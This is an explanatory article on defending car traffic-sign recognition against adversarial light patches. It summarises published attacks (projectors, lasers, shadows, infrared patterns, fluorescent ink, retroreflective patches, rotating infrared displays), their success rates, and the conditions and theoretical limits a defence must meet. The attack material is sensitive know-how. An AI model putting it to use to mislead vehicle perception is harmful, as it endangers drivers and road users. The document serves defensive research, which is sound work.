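# Defending traffic sign recognition against unknown adversarial light patches

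## How cars read traffic signs and how light can mislead them

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is car software that finds traffic signs in camera images and classifies them, for example as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found evidence of windscreen cameras for TSR at at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. The software relies on neural networks trained on photographs of signs. It is well documented that a small, carefully chosen change to the image can make these networks give the wrong class.

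On a real road that change can be a sticker or a painted pattern, which researchers call a printed patch, or it can be light. A light patch is a region of a sign whose appearance an attacker has altered with added, blocked or reflected light to cause a wrong reading. Cameras are often a car's only source of information about traffic signs, as Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues note in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), so there may be no second sensor to check the reading against.

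### From camera to dashboard

A lens focuses light from the road scene onto the sensor, where each pixel adds up the light that falls on it while the shutter is open. The electronics amplify this signal and convert it into a number. *Anti-Aliasing Snapshot HDR Imaging Using Non-Regular Sensing* (Stürzenhofäcker, Klimm and colleagues, 2026) includes two limits in its model of this process. One is random noise, which matters most when few photons arrive, and the other is saturation, the point at which a pixel has reached its highest value and more light no longer changes it. Cameras also record light that people cannot see. According to Kühr and colleagues, the sensors typical of self-driving cars respond to near-infrared light of 780 to 1,000 nanometres, whereas human vision ends at about 760. This light appears red, purple or magenta in the image.

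The software then does two jobs, which *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) describes as detection and classification. Detection draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around anything likely to be a sign. Classification decides which sign it is. Changing illumination, faded colours, motion blur, cluttered backgrounds and partly covered signs make this harder even without an attack, and a light patch can resemble several of these conditions.

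A one-stage network, such as those in the YOLO family, takes in the whole image and outputs boxes and classes together. In a two-stage system, a detector finds the sign, the software crops and rescales that rectangle, and a second network assigns the class. The term "two-stage" also covers detectors such as Mask-RCNN, which first propose candidate regions and then classify them. One-stage systems are simpler and need less computation, but two-stage systems tend to be more accurate. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) measured processing times of 22 milliseconds for the one-stage Yolov3 and 300 for Mask-RCNN. Some designs combine the two approaches. *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) uses a YOLO network only to locate the sign and a small second network to classify it, so a wrong label from the first network does no harm if the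 box is right.

The recogniser is the trained network that assigns the class. In a two-stage system it works only on the cut-out, which can be tiny. The two recognisers that Lovisotto and colleagues attacked take images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a patch covering a tenth of the image alters only about a hundred pixels. The point between cropping and classification is also a natural place for a front-end defence, which processes the image before it reaches the recogniser.

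Most of the experiments use one of two image sets, GTSRB or LISA. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has more than 50,000 images in 43 classes. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong, 2025) uses 39,209 of them for training and 12,630 for testing in one experiment. LISA contains images of US signs from dash-camera video, with each sign's position marked by hand. Researchers commonly use a subset of 16 classes, as *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does.

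After a sign is classified, the car's software still has to decide whether to act on it. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a layer that checks whether a sign is covered, readable and relevant to the car's path, so that the planning software can ignore signs it should not act on. In tests by Wang and colleagues, cars on sale showed a new speed limit only after passing the sign. Three of the four models also kept a detected sign in memory after the researchers had hidden it for 60 seconds, far longer than the three seconds or less typical of object tracking. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it, while making a false sign appear requires success at only one moment.

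The car may simply display the recognized sign on the dashboard, or it may use a speed-limit reading for intelligent speed assistance. This assistance can take the form of acoustic warnings, vibrating warnings, haptic feedback or control of the speed itself (European Union, 2023). According to the European Commission, the driver remains in full control of the speed and can overrule a false prompt, but a self-driving car has no driver to do this.

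### What the attacker is trying to achieve

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network gives a false prediction. Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*, write the aim of a light-patch attack as an optimisation problem. Let x be the image of a clean sign, y its true class, f the recogniser and δ the change that the attacker makes:

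minimise ψ(x + δ, x) subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here ψ measures how different the two images are. The attacker wants the smallest change that still produces a wrong class. Because that condition is awkward to optimise directly, Cao and colleagues turn it into a trade-off:

choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ‖δ‖ₚ

The loss L grows as the recogniser gives less probability to the true class, ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily that size counts against the attacker. Size hardly matters when λ is near zero, but only faint changes are worth making when λ is large.

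This version is untargeted because any wrong class counts as a success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not the reverse, so a defence that looks strong against targeted attacks may still allow many signs to be misread.

What counts as a "small" change depends on the type of attack. In purely digital attacks, it usually means that no pixel changes much. Work on printed patches lets pixels change by any amount but limits the area. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), for example, the attacker controls every pixel inside one connected region and none outside it. Neither definition fits light well, because a projection can cover the whole sign and its effect on each pixel depends on the paint underneath.

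How an attacker finds δ depends on what they know. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, divide attacks accordingly:

- In a white-box attack the attacker knows the network and can calculate how a change to each pixel would affect the loss.
- In a black-box attack they have only its outputs, either a confidence score for each class or just the winning class.
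- A transfer attack is a black-box attack in which they optimise the change on another model and then use it on the target, in the hope that both networks make the same mistake.

Keeping a car's software secret makes an attacker's job harder but should not be counted as a defence. The attacker's realistic option is to develop an attack on another model and transfer it to the car, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Wang and colleagues tried three published printed-patch attacks on four car models, in 30 combinations of attack, source model, car and sign. Only two combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both succeeded in all three runs, against stop-sign detection in the same car. These tests used stickers in bright sunshine, so they provide little evidence about light after dark. In Lovisotto and colleagues' work, projected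 patterns transferred to a proprietary Google image service in up to 100% of cases, but results from a cloud service may not apply to a car.

### A simple model of a lit sign

A short formula captures most of what sets light apart from stickers:

pixel = clip(gain × reflectance × (ambient light + attacking light) + noise)

*Ambient light* is the light that already reaches that spot on the sign from the sun, the sky, street lamps or headlights. *Attacking light* is the light the attacker adds. It is negative for a shadow, which can remove no more than the ambient light. *Reflectance* is the share of the arriving light that the surface reflects towards the camera. It differs by colour, so the formula applies separately to the red, green and blue channels. White paint reflects all three, while red paint reflects mostly red. *Gain* is how strongly the camera turns light into signal, which depends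 on aperture, exposure time and amplification. *Noise* is the sensor's random error, and *clip* limits values to the range a pixel can record.

There are standard models for both the camera sensor and light projected onto a surface. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) models a raw sensor value as light multiplied by gain, plus noise. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021) models a projection as the projected light multiplied by the surface's response, plus an offset for background light.

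Suppose that nothing clips, the gain stays constant and the noise is negligible. Subtracting the clean image from the attacked one then leaves

δ = gain × reflectance × attacking light

so the attacker cannot choose δ freely, because the sign's own paint is one of its factors. A printed patch works on a different term. It replaces the reflectance and leaves the light alone:

δ = gain × (new reflectance − old reflectance) × ambient light

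A sticker can be black or white anywhere on a sign, but Lovisotto and colleagues observed that most projections on a stop sign look reddish. Gnanasambandam and colleagues found that shiny surfaces and strongly saturated colours are hard to alter with a projector, while rough, responsive surfaces are easy to alter.

Daylight matters even more, because added light stands out less as the day brightens. A sticker keeps its contrast with the sign because the same ambient light falls on both. Lovisotto and colleagues put the ambient level at roughly 400 lux at sunrise on a clear day and 18,000 on a sunny day. An attacking light that adds 400 lux would double the brightness of the patch at sunrise but raise it by only about 2% in the sun. In their indoor tests, the attack success rate, the share of attacked frames that the network got wrong, fell as they raised the ambient light from 120 to 600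 lux. Distance has a similar effect, since a beam that spreads to twice the width and height delivers a quarter of the light to each spot. Shadows, by contrast, need direct light to work at all, and an object that blocks a fixed share of the sunlight darkens the sign by the same proportion however bright the day is.

An attacker can also switch the light off, which in the formula means setting it to zero and getting back the clean sign. The attacker can therefore target one passing car and leave nothing for a road crew to find or a defender to study. The infrared display that Kühr and colleagues built is an exception because it has to be mounted at the sign. Researchers also disagree about how stealthy light is. Cao and colleagues credit light patches with outstanding stealth, but Kühr and colleagues argue that only infrared attacks are stealthy, not visible projector and laser attacks. Gnanasambandam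 and colleagues conclude that their own projections cannot be made unnoticeable. Stealth probably depends on the light source.

The formula treats gain as fixed, but *GhostImage* (2020), which concerns light aimed at the camera, found that objects in the image grew darker as the attacking light grew brighter. A strong enough light can therefore alter pixels it does not fall on. The formula also treats reflectance as a single number, while *VIPA* (2026) models it as a function of the light's direction and the camera's position, so the same projection can look different as the car approaches. Under enough light, red and white paint can both reach the maximum value in every channel, and clipping then removes the difference between them.

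### Why the recogniser may have to stay as it is

The obvious remedy is to retrain the recogniser with attacked signs among its examples. That requires access to the network's weights, suitable training images and tests that show the new version still reads ordinary signs. The supplier of a TSR system may have all of these, but a carmaker that buys it as a finished component may have none. Wang and colleagues describe commercial systems as closed-source by default and know of no generally effective way to reverse-engineer them. A frozen recogniser is one whose weights the defender may not change.

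Approval rules may complicate the use of retrained networks. In the annex to its regulation on intelligent speed assistance, the European Commission defines an approved type of system as a combination of specific hardware and overall software architecture that does not differ in essential respects, including performance. The definition does not mention weights or retraining, so a retrained network does not necessarily need fresh approval, but it might if its performance on the road changes noticeably.

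In September 2024, Cao and colleagues took the closed recogniser as their starting point. They objected that existing defences against light patches required retraining, assumed that the defender knew the attack and its pattern in advance, or needed new hardware on the vehicle. They concluded that universal protection against the various light-patch attacks "is still an open problem". They wanted a defence that leaves the recogniser and the car's hardware unchanged and is patch-agnostic, meaning that it uses no knowledge of the patch's pattern, shape, size, position or light source.

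They wrote this when introducing SafeSign, their own module for repairing the sign image before recognition, so their verdict describes the field before SafeSign. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still leaves a universal defence to future work, but it covers adversarial patches and image noise in general, so it is only indirect evidence about light.

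## What a universal defence must do, and what no defence can do

Cao and colleagues called universal protection an open problem, but "universal" can mean very different things. A module might repair every image in a published test set and still fail against an attacker who has studied the module, or be too slow to use in a moving car. Six conditions make the term specific enough to check whether a defence qualifies.

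### The six conditions

1. The developers have fitted nothing in the defence to the attacks it will face. This rules out more than training on those attacks, because thresholds, mask sizes and other settings can also carry knowledge of them. In the comparison in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, every defence that needed training learned from clean images only. Cao and colleagues trained SafeSign on artificial patterns instead of the four published attacks in their final test. However, they chose the number of camera views per input after measuring accuracy against those four attacks.

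2. The recogniser stays frozen. In a stricter version of this condition, the defender cannot use its gradients either. These are the calculations of how a small change to each pixel would alter the output. SafeSign meets only the looser version, because its own training minimises L(f(S(x)), y), the loss of the recogniser f on the image that the module S has repaired. Standard training methods trace that loss back through f to adjust S, which requires access to the inside of f. A carmaker with a sealed component would have to train S on a substitute recogniser, or train it to reproduce clean images without any recogniser.

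3. The defence holds against an adaptive attack, which someone who knows the defence has optimised against it. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested two image-processing defences on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Local Gradient Smoothing weakens regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they often do in adversarial patches. With a patch covering about 2% of the image, accuracy was 78% when the attacker ignored the defence and 14% when the attacker took it into account. Digital Watermarking, which masks regions with an unusually strong influence on the network's loss, fell from 56% to 13%. These were digital patches and not light, but both methods are front-end defences.

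4. Clean accuracy survives, including in ordinary shadow, glare and rain. Almost every sign that a car passes is free of any attack, so small losses add up. Cao and colleagues report that SafeSign changed accuracy on authentic signs by less than 0.5% on average. If a car read 200 signs a day from one image each, a loss of half a percentage point would mean one extra misreading a day. Ordinary shadows may be harder to handle than a clean test set. The shadow attack in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* lowers the lightness inside a polygon, and the shadow of a building can do much the same.

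5. The defence runs within the time and computing power available in a car. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires speed assistance systems to determine a numerical limit no later than 2.0 seconds after passing the sign, with a separate allowance below 20 km/h. At 130 km/h a car covers 72 metres in that time. This may be acceptable for a speed limit, but a car has to recognise a stop sign before reaching it. Cao and colleagues settled on six views per input because accuracy levelled off there and more views would take longer to process. Some defences that come with a proof are far more demanding: the one in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* can need 666 runs of the recogniser for a single image.

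6. The defence works on physically captured images. Pasting a pattern into a stored photograph can leave out the spread of the beam, the angle of the sign and the camera's automatic exposure. Cao and colleagues generated 3,000 images for each of their four attacks and report no physical captures. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected infrared patterns onto real signs and also tested them from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. They released a set of infrared sign images, GTSRB-IR-100, that other researchers can use.

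Meeting some of these conditions is much easier than meeting all of them. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested defences that process the camera image before recognition, against an attack that uses an image generator to alter a sign's appearance. The defences needed no retraining and kept the delay within real-time limits. But at high strength, most of them only partly stopped the attack, and reducing the number of brightness levels did not help. With NAPGuard, a method for locating patches, the system still detected 97% of clean signs, but the protection seemed to be the weakest.

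### The goal as a formula

As before, f is the recogniser, x the image of a clean sign and y its true class. Let d be an attack. A(x, d) is the image that the camera records when the attacker applies d to that sign, and D is the set of attacks that the defence is supposed to cover. The goal is to find one front-end module S such that

f(S(A(x, d))) = y for every sign image x and every attack d in D

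If the module combines several frames, x stands for the whole sequence.

A single S has to work for every d, because the type of attack is not known in advance. Finding a separate module for each attack, such as one filter for infrared spots and another for shadows, is much easier. However, a collection of such filters meets the goal only if something in the car can also use the image to choose the right one. That selector is then part of S and is also open to attack.

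No recogniser reads every clean sign correctly, so in practice developers would claim a percentage. Chiang and colleagues define a worst-case accuracy for patches, which becomes the following once S is included:

worst-case accuracy = average over x of [minimum over d in D of correct(x, d)]

Here correct(x, d) is 1 if the system reads the attacked sign correctly and 0 otherwise, so the minimum is 1 only when no attack in D succeeds against that sign.

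Worst-case accuracy can be far below the average accuracy over a set of attacked images, which is what most experiments report. Suppose D contains 100 patches, and the defence corrects 95 of them on every sign and the other five on none. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because an attacker can always pick one of those five. Testers usually cannot try every attack in D, so the accuracy they measure is an upper bound on the worst case. Chiang and colleagues warn that this bound can be very loose if the attack used in the test is weak.

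The developers' claim has no definite meaning until they state D, the set of attacks it covers. If D contains only an attack that leaves the image unchanged, a module that returns every image as it received it meets the goal as well as the recogniser allows. If D contains one known pattern of light, subtracting that pattern may be enough. Adding attacks to D can make the task harder but never easier, so success on a small set does not establish success on a larger one.

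A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as an integral part of a defence and argues that claims without one are often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. Claims of "universal" protection can have both problems. If a critic defeats the module with a very bright projector, its developers can reply that they never meant beams that bright. If they did mean every possible beam, the critic can refute the claim by turning the whole image white.

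*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031, against an attacker with full access to the network. A similar claim about light might be 90% worst-case accuracy on a named set of signs when a projector adds at most half as much light as the sign already receives. It would also include the range of distances and whether the attacker knows both the module and the recogniser.

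### When two signs give the same image

However good the module is, D cannot contain every possible attack. If one attack on a "50" sign and another on an "80" sign leave the camera with exactly the same image, the module produces one repaired image and the recogniser gives it one class, which is wrong for at least one of the signs. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call such a pair "adversarially indistinguishable". This limit applies however S and f work, so a larger network or more training data cannot remove it. Answering at random does not help either, since a random answer is right at most half the time on average if the two signs are equally likely.

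Replacing the frozen recogniser would not remove this limit. If a front-end module could identify the sign from the attacked image, it could draw a clean picture of that sign for the recogniser to classify. In principle, a front-end module can therefore do whatever any new recogniser could do with the same image, though such a module may be hard to build.

Often the attacked images of two signs will overlap only partly. In that case there is a lower bound on the error of any method. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probability distributions of the attacked images of the two signs, and suppose that a car encounters both signs equally often. Then

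error ≥ (1 − TV(P₁, P₂)) / 2

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₁ and P₂ give to the same set of images. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Any fixed method reads some set B of images as the first sign. It misreads the first sign with probability 1 − P₁(B) and the second with probability at least P₂(B). Since each sign appears half the time, the total error is at least half of 1 − (P₁(B) − P₂(B)). The difference P₁(B) − P₂(B) is at most TV, which gives the bound.

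The more the attacked images of two signs overlap, the more often any method must confuse them. If the overlap is complete, no method can do better than a coin toss, so the error is at least 50%. If 30% of the probability overlaps, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.7 and the error is at least 15%. A recogniser with 43 classes cannot do better on these two signs, because naming a third sign would also be a mistake.

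Dohmatob (2020) notes in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* that, for fixed distributions, the best possible classifier reaches this bound exactly. But an attacker can choose the distributions and will try to bring them as close together as possible. Bhagoji and colleagues handle this by pairing images of one class with images of the other. They give a pair the value 0 if the attacker can make the two images identical and 1 if not. If C is the lowest average value over all ways of pairing, the lowest possible error is (1 − C)/2. A brighter projector can make more pairs identical, which lowers C and raises the unavoidable error. Dohmatob proves a lower bound of the same form for general attack models, including attacks that a simple limit on the distance between images cannot describe.

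Real networks can do much worse than this limit. Bhagoji and colleagues compared the limit with the best robust networks of the time on three standard sets of small images. The gap widened as they allowed the attacker larger changes, most of all on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a task is impossible.

The limit also depends on the module's inputs. If the module receives several frames, the attacker has to make two whole sequences match. A map can also supply evidence that is unaffected by light on the sign.

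### What light destroys and what it leaves

An 8-bit sensor records brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. The numbers below are invented for illustration and describe one colour channel of a sign with bright letters on a darker background.

| Change to the image | Letters | Background | Can software recover the letters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 90 | Yes |
| Light adds 170 to both | 255 | 255 | No |
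| Shadow multiplies both by 0.4 | 84 | 36 | Yes |
| Light adds 120 to the background only | 210 | 210 | No |
| Shadow multiplies both by 0.01 | 2 | 1 | Doubtful |

Adding 170 would take the letters to 380 and the background to 260, but the sensor records at most 255, so both would come out as 255 and the letters would be lost. A sign with different words in the same colours would give the same image, making the two signs indistinguishable. On a real sign, the brighter paint would reflect more of the added light than the darker paint, but both values would still clip.

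The shadow that multiplies both values by 0.4 leaves 84 and 36. Their ratio is still 7 to 3, so stretching the brightness range restores the letters, even if the depth of the shadow is unknown. The recogniser may well misread the darkened sign, but the image still contains the information needed to read it.

An attacker can also erase the letters without clipping, by lighting only the background until it is as bright as they are. In this example, that would take about 1.3 times the light the background already receives, and the attacker would have to align it closely with the lettering. A deep enough shadow can also remove information, because sensor noise could hide the difference between 2 and 1.

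Colour can preserve information that brightness alone would lose. If red light saturates the red channel across a stop sign, the white letters can still stand out in the green and blue channels, where the red paint reflects little. A module that converted the image to grey before repairing it could lose this contrast.

Some light patches therefore destroy information, while others only mislead the recogniser, and a misreading alone does not show which has happened. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* provides an example using masks instead of light. An ordinary network's error was about 3% when a small square at the edge of a sign was covered, but between 50% and 59% when the square was near the centre. The paper explains that "30", "50" and "80" look the same once the digits are hidden. Yet training the same network on masked images removed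 this weakness, so many of the covered images must still have contained enough to identify the sign. With a frozen recogniser, the front-end module would have to bring out that evidence itself.

If an attack removes the information needed to read a sign, the system can still refuse to guess. Under European Commission rules, a speed assistance system that has no limit available for certain listed reasons must already give the driver a dedicated signal and show a question mark next to any assumed limit. Refusing to answer lets an attacker hide a sign, but Zimmer and colleagues consider it more dangerous for a car to read a stop sign as "speed limit 50" than to lose the recognition service. A defence could therefore sensibly claim to give a correct reading for attacks in D and, for stronger attacks, either a correct reading or none.

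### Choosing which attacks to cover

A usable set D would include the light patches that mislead the recogniser and exclude those that erase the information identifying the sign. Limits on patch size separate the two poorly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* gives a guarantee for one square patch covering 2.4% of the image, but a shadow can cover half a sign and leave it readable. In the infrared attack by Zimmer and colleagues, the light shifts the sign's colour and the areas it does not reach form the pattern, so most of the sign may change. However, a patch that covers only one digit may remove everything that distinguishes two speed limits.

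Human legibility is a more natural boundary for D, which would then contain every light patch that leaves a person able to read the sign. Since road signs are made for people, this is close to what most buyers would expect of a universal defence. It also fits the argument about identical images, because if people can reliably tell the attacked signs apart in the camera's own images, those images must differ, and software could in principle tell them apart too.

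This boundary still needs a precise definition, because people differ in eyesight and can guess a sign from its shape or surroundings. Testers could show viewers the same cut-out that the recogniser receives, for a fixed time, and count the patched sign as legible if 95% of them name it correctly. The test would need to include easily confused signs, such as different speed limits, so that viewers could not succeed on shape alone. Recognising every legible sign is a reasonable minimum to ask of a defence, but software could also handle some attacks that make a sign illegible to people, because it can amplify a difference of a few brightness steps that no viewer would notice.

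The viewers have to judge the camera image and not the sign itself because some attacks, such as that of Kühr and colleagues, use infrared light. Someone at the roadside sees an ordinary sign however strong that light is, even if the camera has lost the lettering altogether. If D included every attack that left the sign legible at the roadside, it would include attacks that no defence could handle. When the viewers judge the camera image, D includes weak infrared patterns but excludes those that erase the lettering.

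Leaving infrared out of D entirely would be hard to justify for cars whose cameras can record it. According to Zimmer and colleagues, modern cars often lack an infrared filter because a filter adds cost, weakens vision in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. They found that infrared affected the red channel most, so the green and blue channels may retain some of the sign's lettering.

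An attack can do more harm when the driver cannot read the sign either. A driver who sees a normal stop sign can correct the car's mistake, but a visible beam that wipes out the lettering may leave both driver and car unable to read it. Official approval tests do not establish which of these cases a defence should cover. The European Commission's tests of speed-limit reading use signs without significant damage, such as fading or vandalism, so passing them is not evidence of protection against an attacker.

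Nobody can show viewers every possible patch, so developers also need measurable physical limits. These would include the light's wavelengths, its strength relative to the ambient light, and the distances and camera settings at which the defence is promised to work. Developers could then have viewers check patches close to those limits, where a sign is most likely to become illegible.

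## The light attacks a defence must cover

Published attacks are a good starting point for D, the set of attacks that a defence is claimed to handle. They range from a plain shadow to a spinning infrared display. Their success rates are hard to compare because some researchers added simulated light to stored photographs while others filmed real signs from a moving car, and because the rates depend on whether the attack was targeted.

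### The four attacks used to test SafeSign

Cao and colleagues' final test of SafeSign used four kinds of pattern from earlier work: projected graffiti, laser lines, artificial shadows and infrared spots.

The projected patterns go back to SLAP, the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues. A projector gives the attacker more freedom than the other three light sources because it can light each part of the sign in a different colour and change the pattern from moment to moment. However, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *ITPATCH* that people can easily trace the beam to its source, and they put the projector's price at roughly $1,500 to $44,000.

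Duan and colleagues (2021) used a visible laser, which adds a bright line to the image. According to a comparison by Kühr and colleagues, the attacker can choose when to fire the laser but cannot adapt the pattern once the attack is in place. They also report that the laser attack does not transfer between models, whereas SLAP does.

The attack by Zhong and colleagues (2022), which casts a shadow on the sign, is the only one of the four that removes light. The attacker can choose the shadow's shape and position but has little control over its colour. People can see the shadow, but few would find it suspicious. However, the attack needs an obstacle to cast the shadow, and Yuan and colleagues argue that an object in front of a sign attracts attention. A second light source, such as a street lamp, would also make the shadow fainter.

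Sato and colleagues (2024) aimed an infrared laser at the sign. Its reflection appears as a large spot in the camera image but is invisible to people. The attacker can control little beyond the spot's position and strength. Zimmer and colleagues argue that such an attack can only lower the recogniser's confidence in the correct class and cannot make it pick a specific wrong class.

RFLA (2023) attacked recognisers with reflected light, and Hsiao and colleagues (2024) used natural light. SafeSign's four test attacks include neither, but they do include added and removed light, and visible and infrared light, so they are more varied than four projector patterns would be. Later attacks put part of the light source on the sign itself and control infrared light with much of the flexibility of a projector.

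### Ink and reflectors fixed to the sign

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Fluorescent Veil*, introduced FIPatch, which they called ITPatch in the 2024 version. The attacker paints part of a sign with fluorescent ink that is almost transparent until ultraviolet light falls on it. The ink absorbs the ultraviolet and re-emits part of the energy at a longer wavelength, as a visible glow. People cannot see the ultraviolet beam, but a driver looking at the sign during the attack could see the glow.

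Because the ink emits light of its own, it adds a term that the simple model of a lit sign lacks:

δ ≈ gain × emitted light

The sign's paint no longer matters, so green ink can glow even on red paint. But the attacker must reach the sign and apply the ink beforehand.

In their digital tests, Yuan and colleagues simulated the ink by blending its colour with the sign:

new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × ink colour

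Here α is the opacity of the glow, set between 0.7 and 0.9. At α = 0.8, a difference of 120 brightness steps between a letter and its background shrinks to 24. Software could still amplify this faint difference, so the simulated glow hides the lettering without quite erasing it. A real glow, however, could saturate the sensor.

Attacks using one glowing circle per sign, optimised against the recogniser under attack, succeeded 99% to 100% of the time on eight recognisers. When the circle was optimised against one recogniser and used on another, the success rate fell to between 69% and 95%. More ink generally helped the attacker. In a separate test, going from one circle to five raised the rate from 88% to 98% on ResNet50 and from 49% to 78% on Inception v3, two widely used image networks. Of the 27 colours tested, a pale blue worked best on a small network and yellow worked best on ResNet50,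 so a filter tuned to one colour of glow would miss others.

In the physical tests, the front cameras of a Tesla Model Y filmed the sign, and a separate computer ran the recognition software on the video. An attack counted as a success only if the software read the sign correctly while the lamp was off. In low light, at least 98.31% of attempts to change a sign's class or make a false sign appear succeeded, as did at least 87.81% of attempts to hide a sign. Five common defences reduced the success rate only to 96.72%.

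Over five days, the ink became slightly more visible when the lamp was off, reaching an opacity of up to 0.1, though Yuan and colleagues say that neither drivers nor cameras would notice this from a passing car.

A retroreflective patch sends light back towards its source, so an approaching car's headlights make it shine into that car's camera, and the attacker needs no roadside lamp. *WIP* (2024), a work-in-progress paper on such patches, reports that they disrupted sign detection in 100% of simulated attacks but at most 90% of physical ones. The attacker presumably cannot target one car, since any passing car's headlights would set the patch off. Like a sticker, the patch changes the sign's reflectance, but the change depends on the direction of the light. A defender who inspects the sign by day may therefore see something quite different from what the camera records at night.

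### Infrared patterns across the whole sign

Zimmer and colleagues tried to use infrared light to make a recognition system misread a sign as one the attacker chose, which the laser attack could not do. Their light covers the whole sign except for a pattern of small squares. The squares keep their normal colours while the rest of the sign shifts, mostly towards red.

They model the change in each colour channel c as

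attacked value = normal value in c + ρ(c) × normal value in red

The factor ρ(c) is largest for the red channel. The normal red value stands in for how strongly the paint reflects infrared, which an ordinary photograph does not record. In an invented example, a spot has a red value of 100 and a green value of 50, and ρ is 0.8 for red and 0.2 for green. The red value rises by 0.8 × 100 to 180, and the green value rises by 0.2 × 100 to 70. The lamp's output is fixed, so ρ shrinks as the ambient light grows.

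To choose the squares, a search program moves some of them at random and keeps the new layout if the recogniser becomes more likely to make the desired mistake. It needs only the recogniser's confidence scores. At 10 lux, a very dim level, the digital tests on GTSRB gave these results for three dangerous misreadings:

- When the aim was to turn a speed limit into the lowest limit, 96.1% of attacks succeeded, after 128 queries to the recogniser on average.
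- When the aim was to turn it into the highest limit, 99.9% succeeded, after 28 queries.
- When the aim was to turn a stop sign into a chosen speed limit, 76.4% succeeded, after 376 queries.

The stop sign was probably the hardest to attack because it looks least like its target. On LISA, which has fewer classes, even this attack succeeded in 98.5% of cases.

These rates apply when the attacker has access to the recogniser's scores. In untargeted transfer attacks between four networks, the success rate dropped from over 95% to between 56% and 77%.

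The physical tests used ten patterns for each kind of misreading. In a basement, with about 1,000 lux falling on the sign, every pattern worked. In a car park, nine of the ten patterns worked for braking, eight for acceleration and all ten for ignoring a stop sign. Outdoors, seven of ten patterns caused a yield sign to be misread as a priority road sign. The patterns also worked in most camera positions between 4 and 9 metres from the sign, and nine out of ten worked with a second model of camera.

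The researchers then drove towards the sign from 30 metres away. Depending on the attack's aim, it succeeded in 80% to 99% of frames at 10 km/h and in 84% to 98% at 30 km/h. In one video of 163 frames, all but one frame had the same misreading, so a check that looks for flickering labels would have had little to detect.

In the static tests, the recogniser read the sign correctly under unpatterned infrared light, so the colour shift alone was not enough to cause the misreadings. The layout of the squares also mattered, so a front-end defence might succeed by disturbing the layout without restoring the original colours.

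### One projection against several classifiers

An attacker who does not know which recogniser a car uses could try to mislead several at once. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAPAA*, did this with a projector, though they tested it on household objects such as a teddy bear and not on traffic signs. Their method lowers a weighted sum of the scores that the classifiers give to the true class y:

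w₁z₁(y) + w₂z₂(y) + … + wₙzₙ(y)

Here zₖ(y) is the raw score from classifier k, and wₖ is that classifier's weight. Whenever the simulated attack works and the colour change is large enough, the program switches to making the projection less visible. It also concentrates the light on the parts of the object that matter most to the classifiers.

Across ten objects, seven camera positions or zoom settings and three classifiers, the projections succeeded in 82% of cases, compared with 65% for an earlier method that attacked each classifier separately. Concentrating the light on important areas did not raise the average success rate, but it made the projection less noticeable. Under the strictest limit on visibility, the colour changes in the camera image were close to the smallest that people notice, and 75% of attacks still worked, so a defence cannot assume that the light will be conspicuous.

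Success was much lower, at 29% to 58%, against four classifiers not used in the optimisation. The earlier method reached 27% to 55% on the same four, so attacking several classifiers at once brought only a small gain against unknown ones. The projections were also less effective when the camera moved. In an additional test on the teddy bear with four classifiers, the success rate was 94% from the original position and 49% across several positions. The lower figure is more relevant to roads because a car's viewpoint changes constantly as it approaches a sign.

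### A rotating display in front of the sign

Kühr and colleagues mounted a small rotating arm of infrared lamps in front of a sign. The arm turns too fast for the eye to follow and looks almost transparent, but a camera can record a bright disc or a set of sectors. An attacker can switch the lamps on remotely for one car and change the shape without returning to the sign.

The camera captures the full shape only if its exposure lasts for at least one turn:

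exposure time ≥ 1 / turns per second

At 50 turns per second, for example, one turn would take 20 milliseconds. Cameras use much shorter exposures in bright daylight, so this attack is limited to dusk and night.

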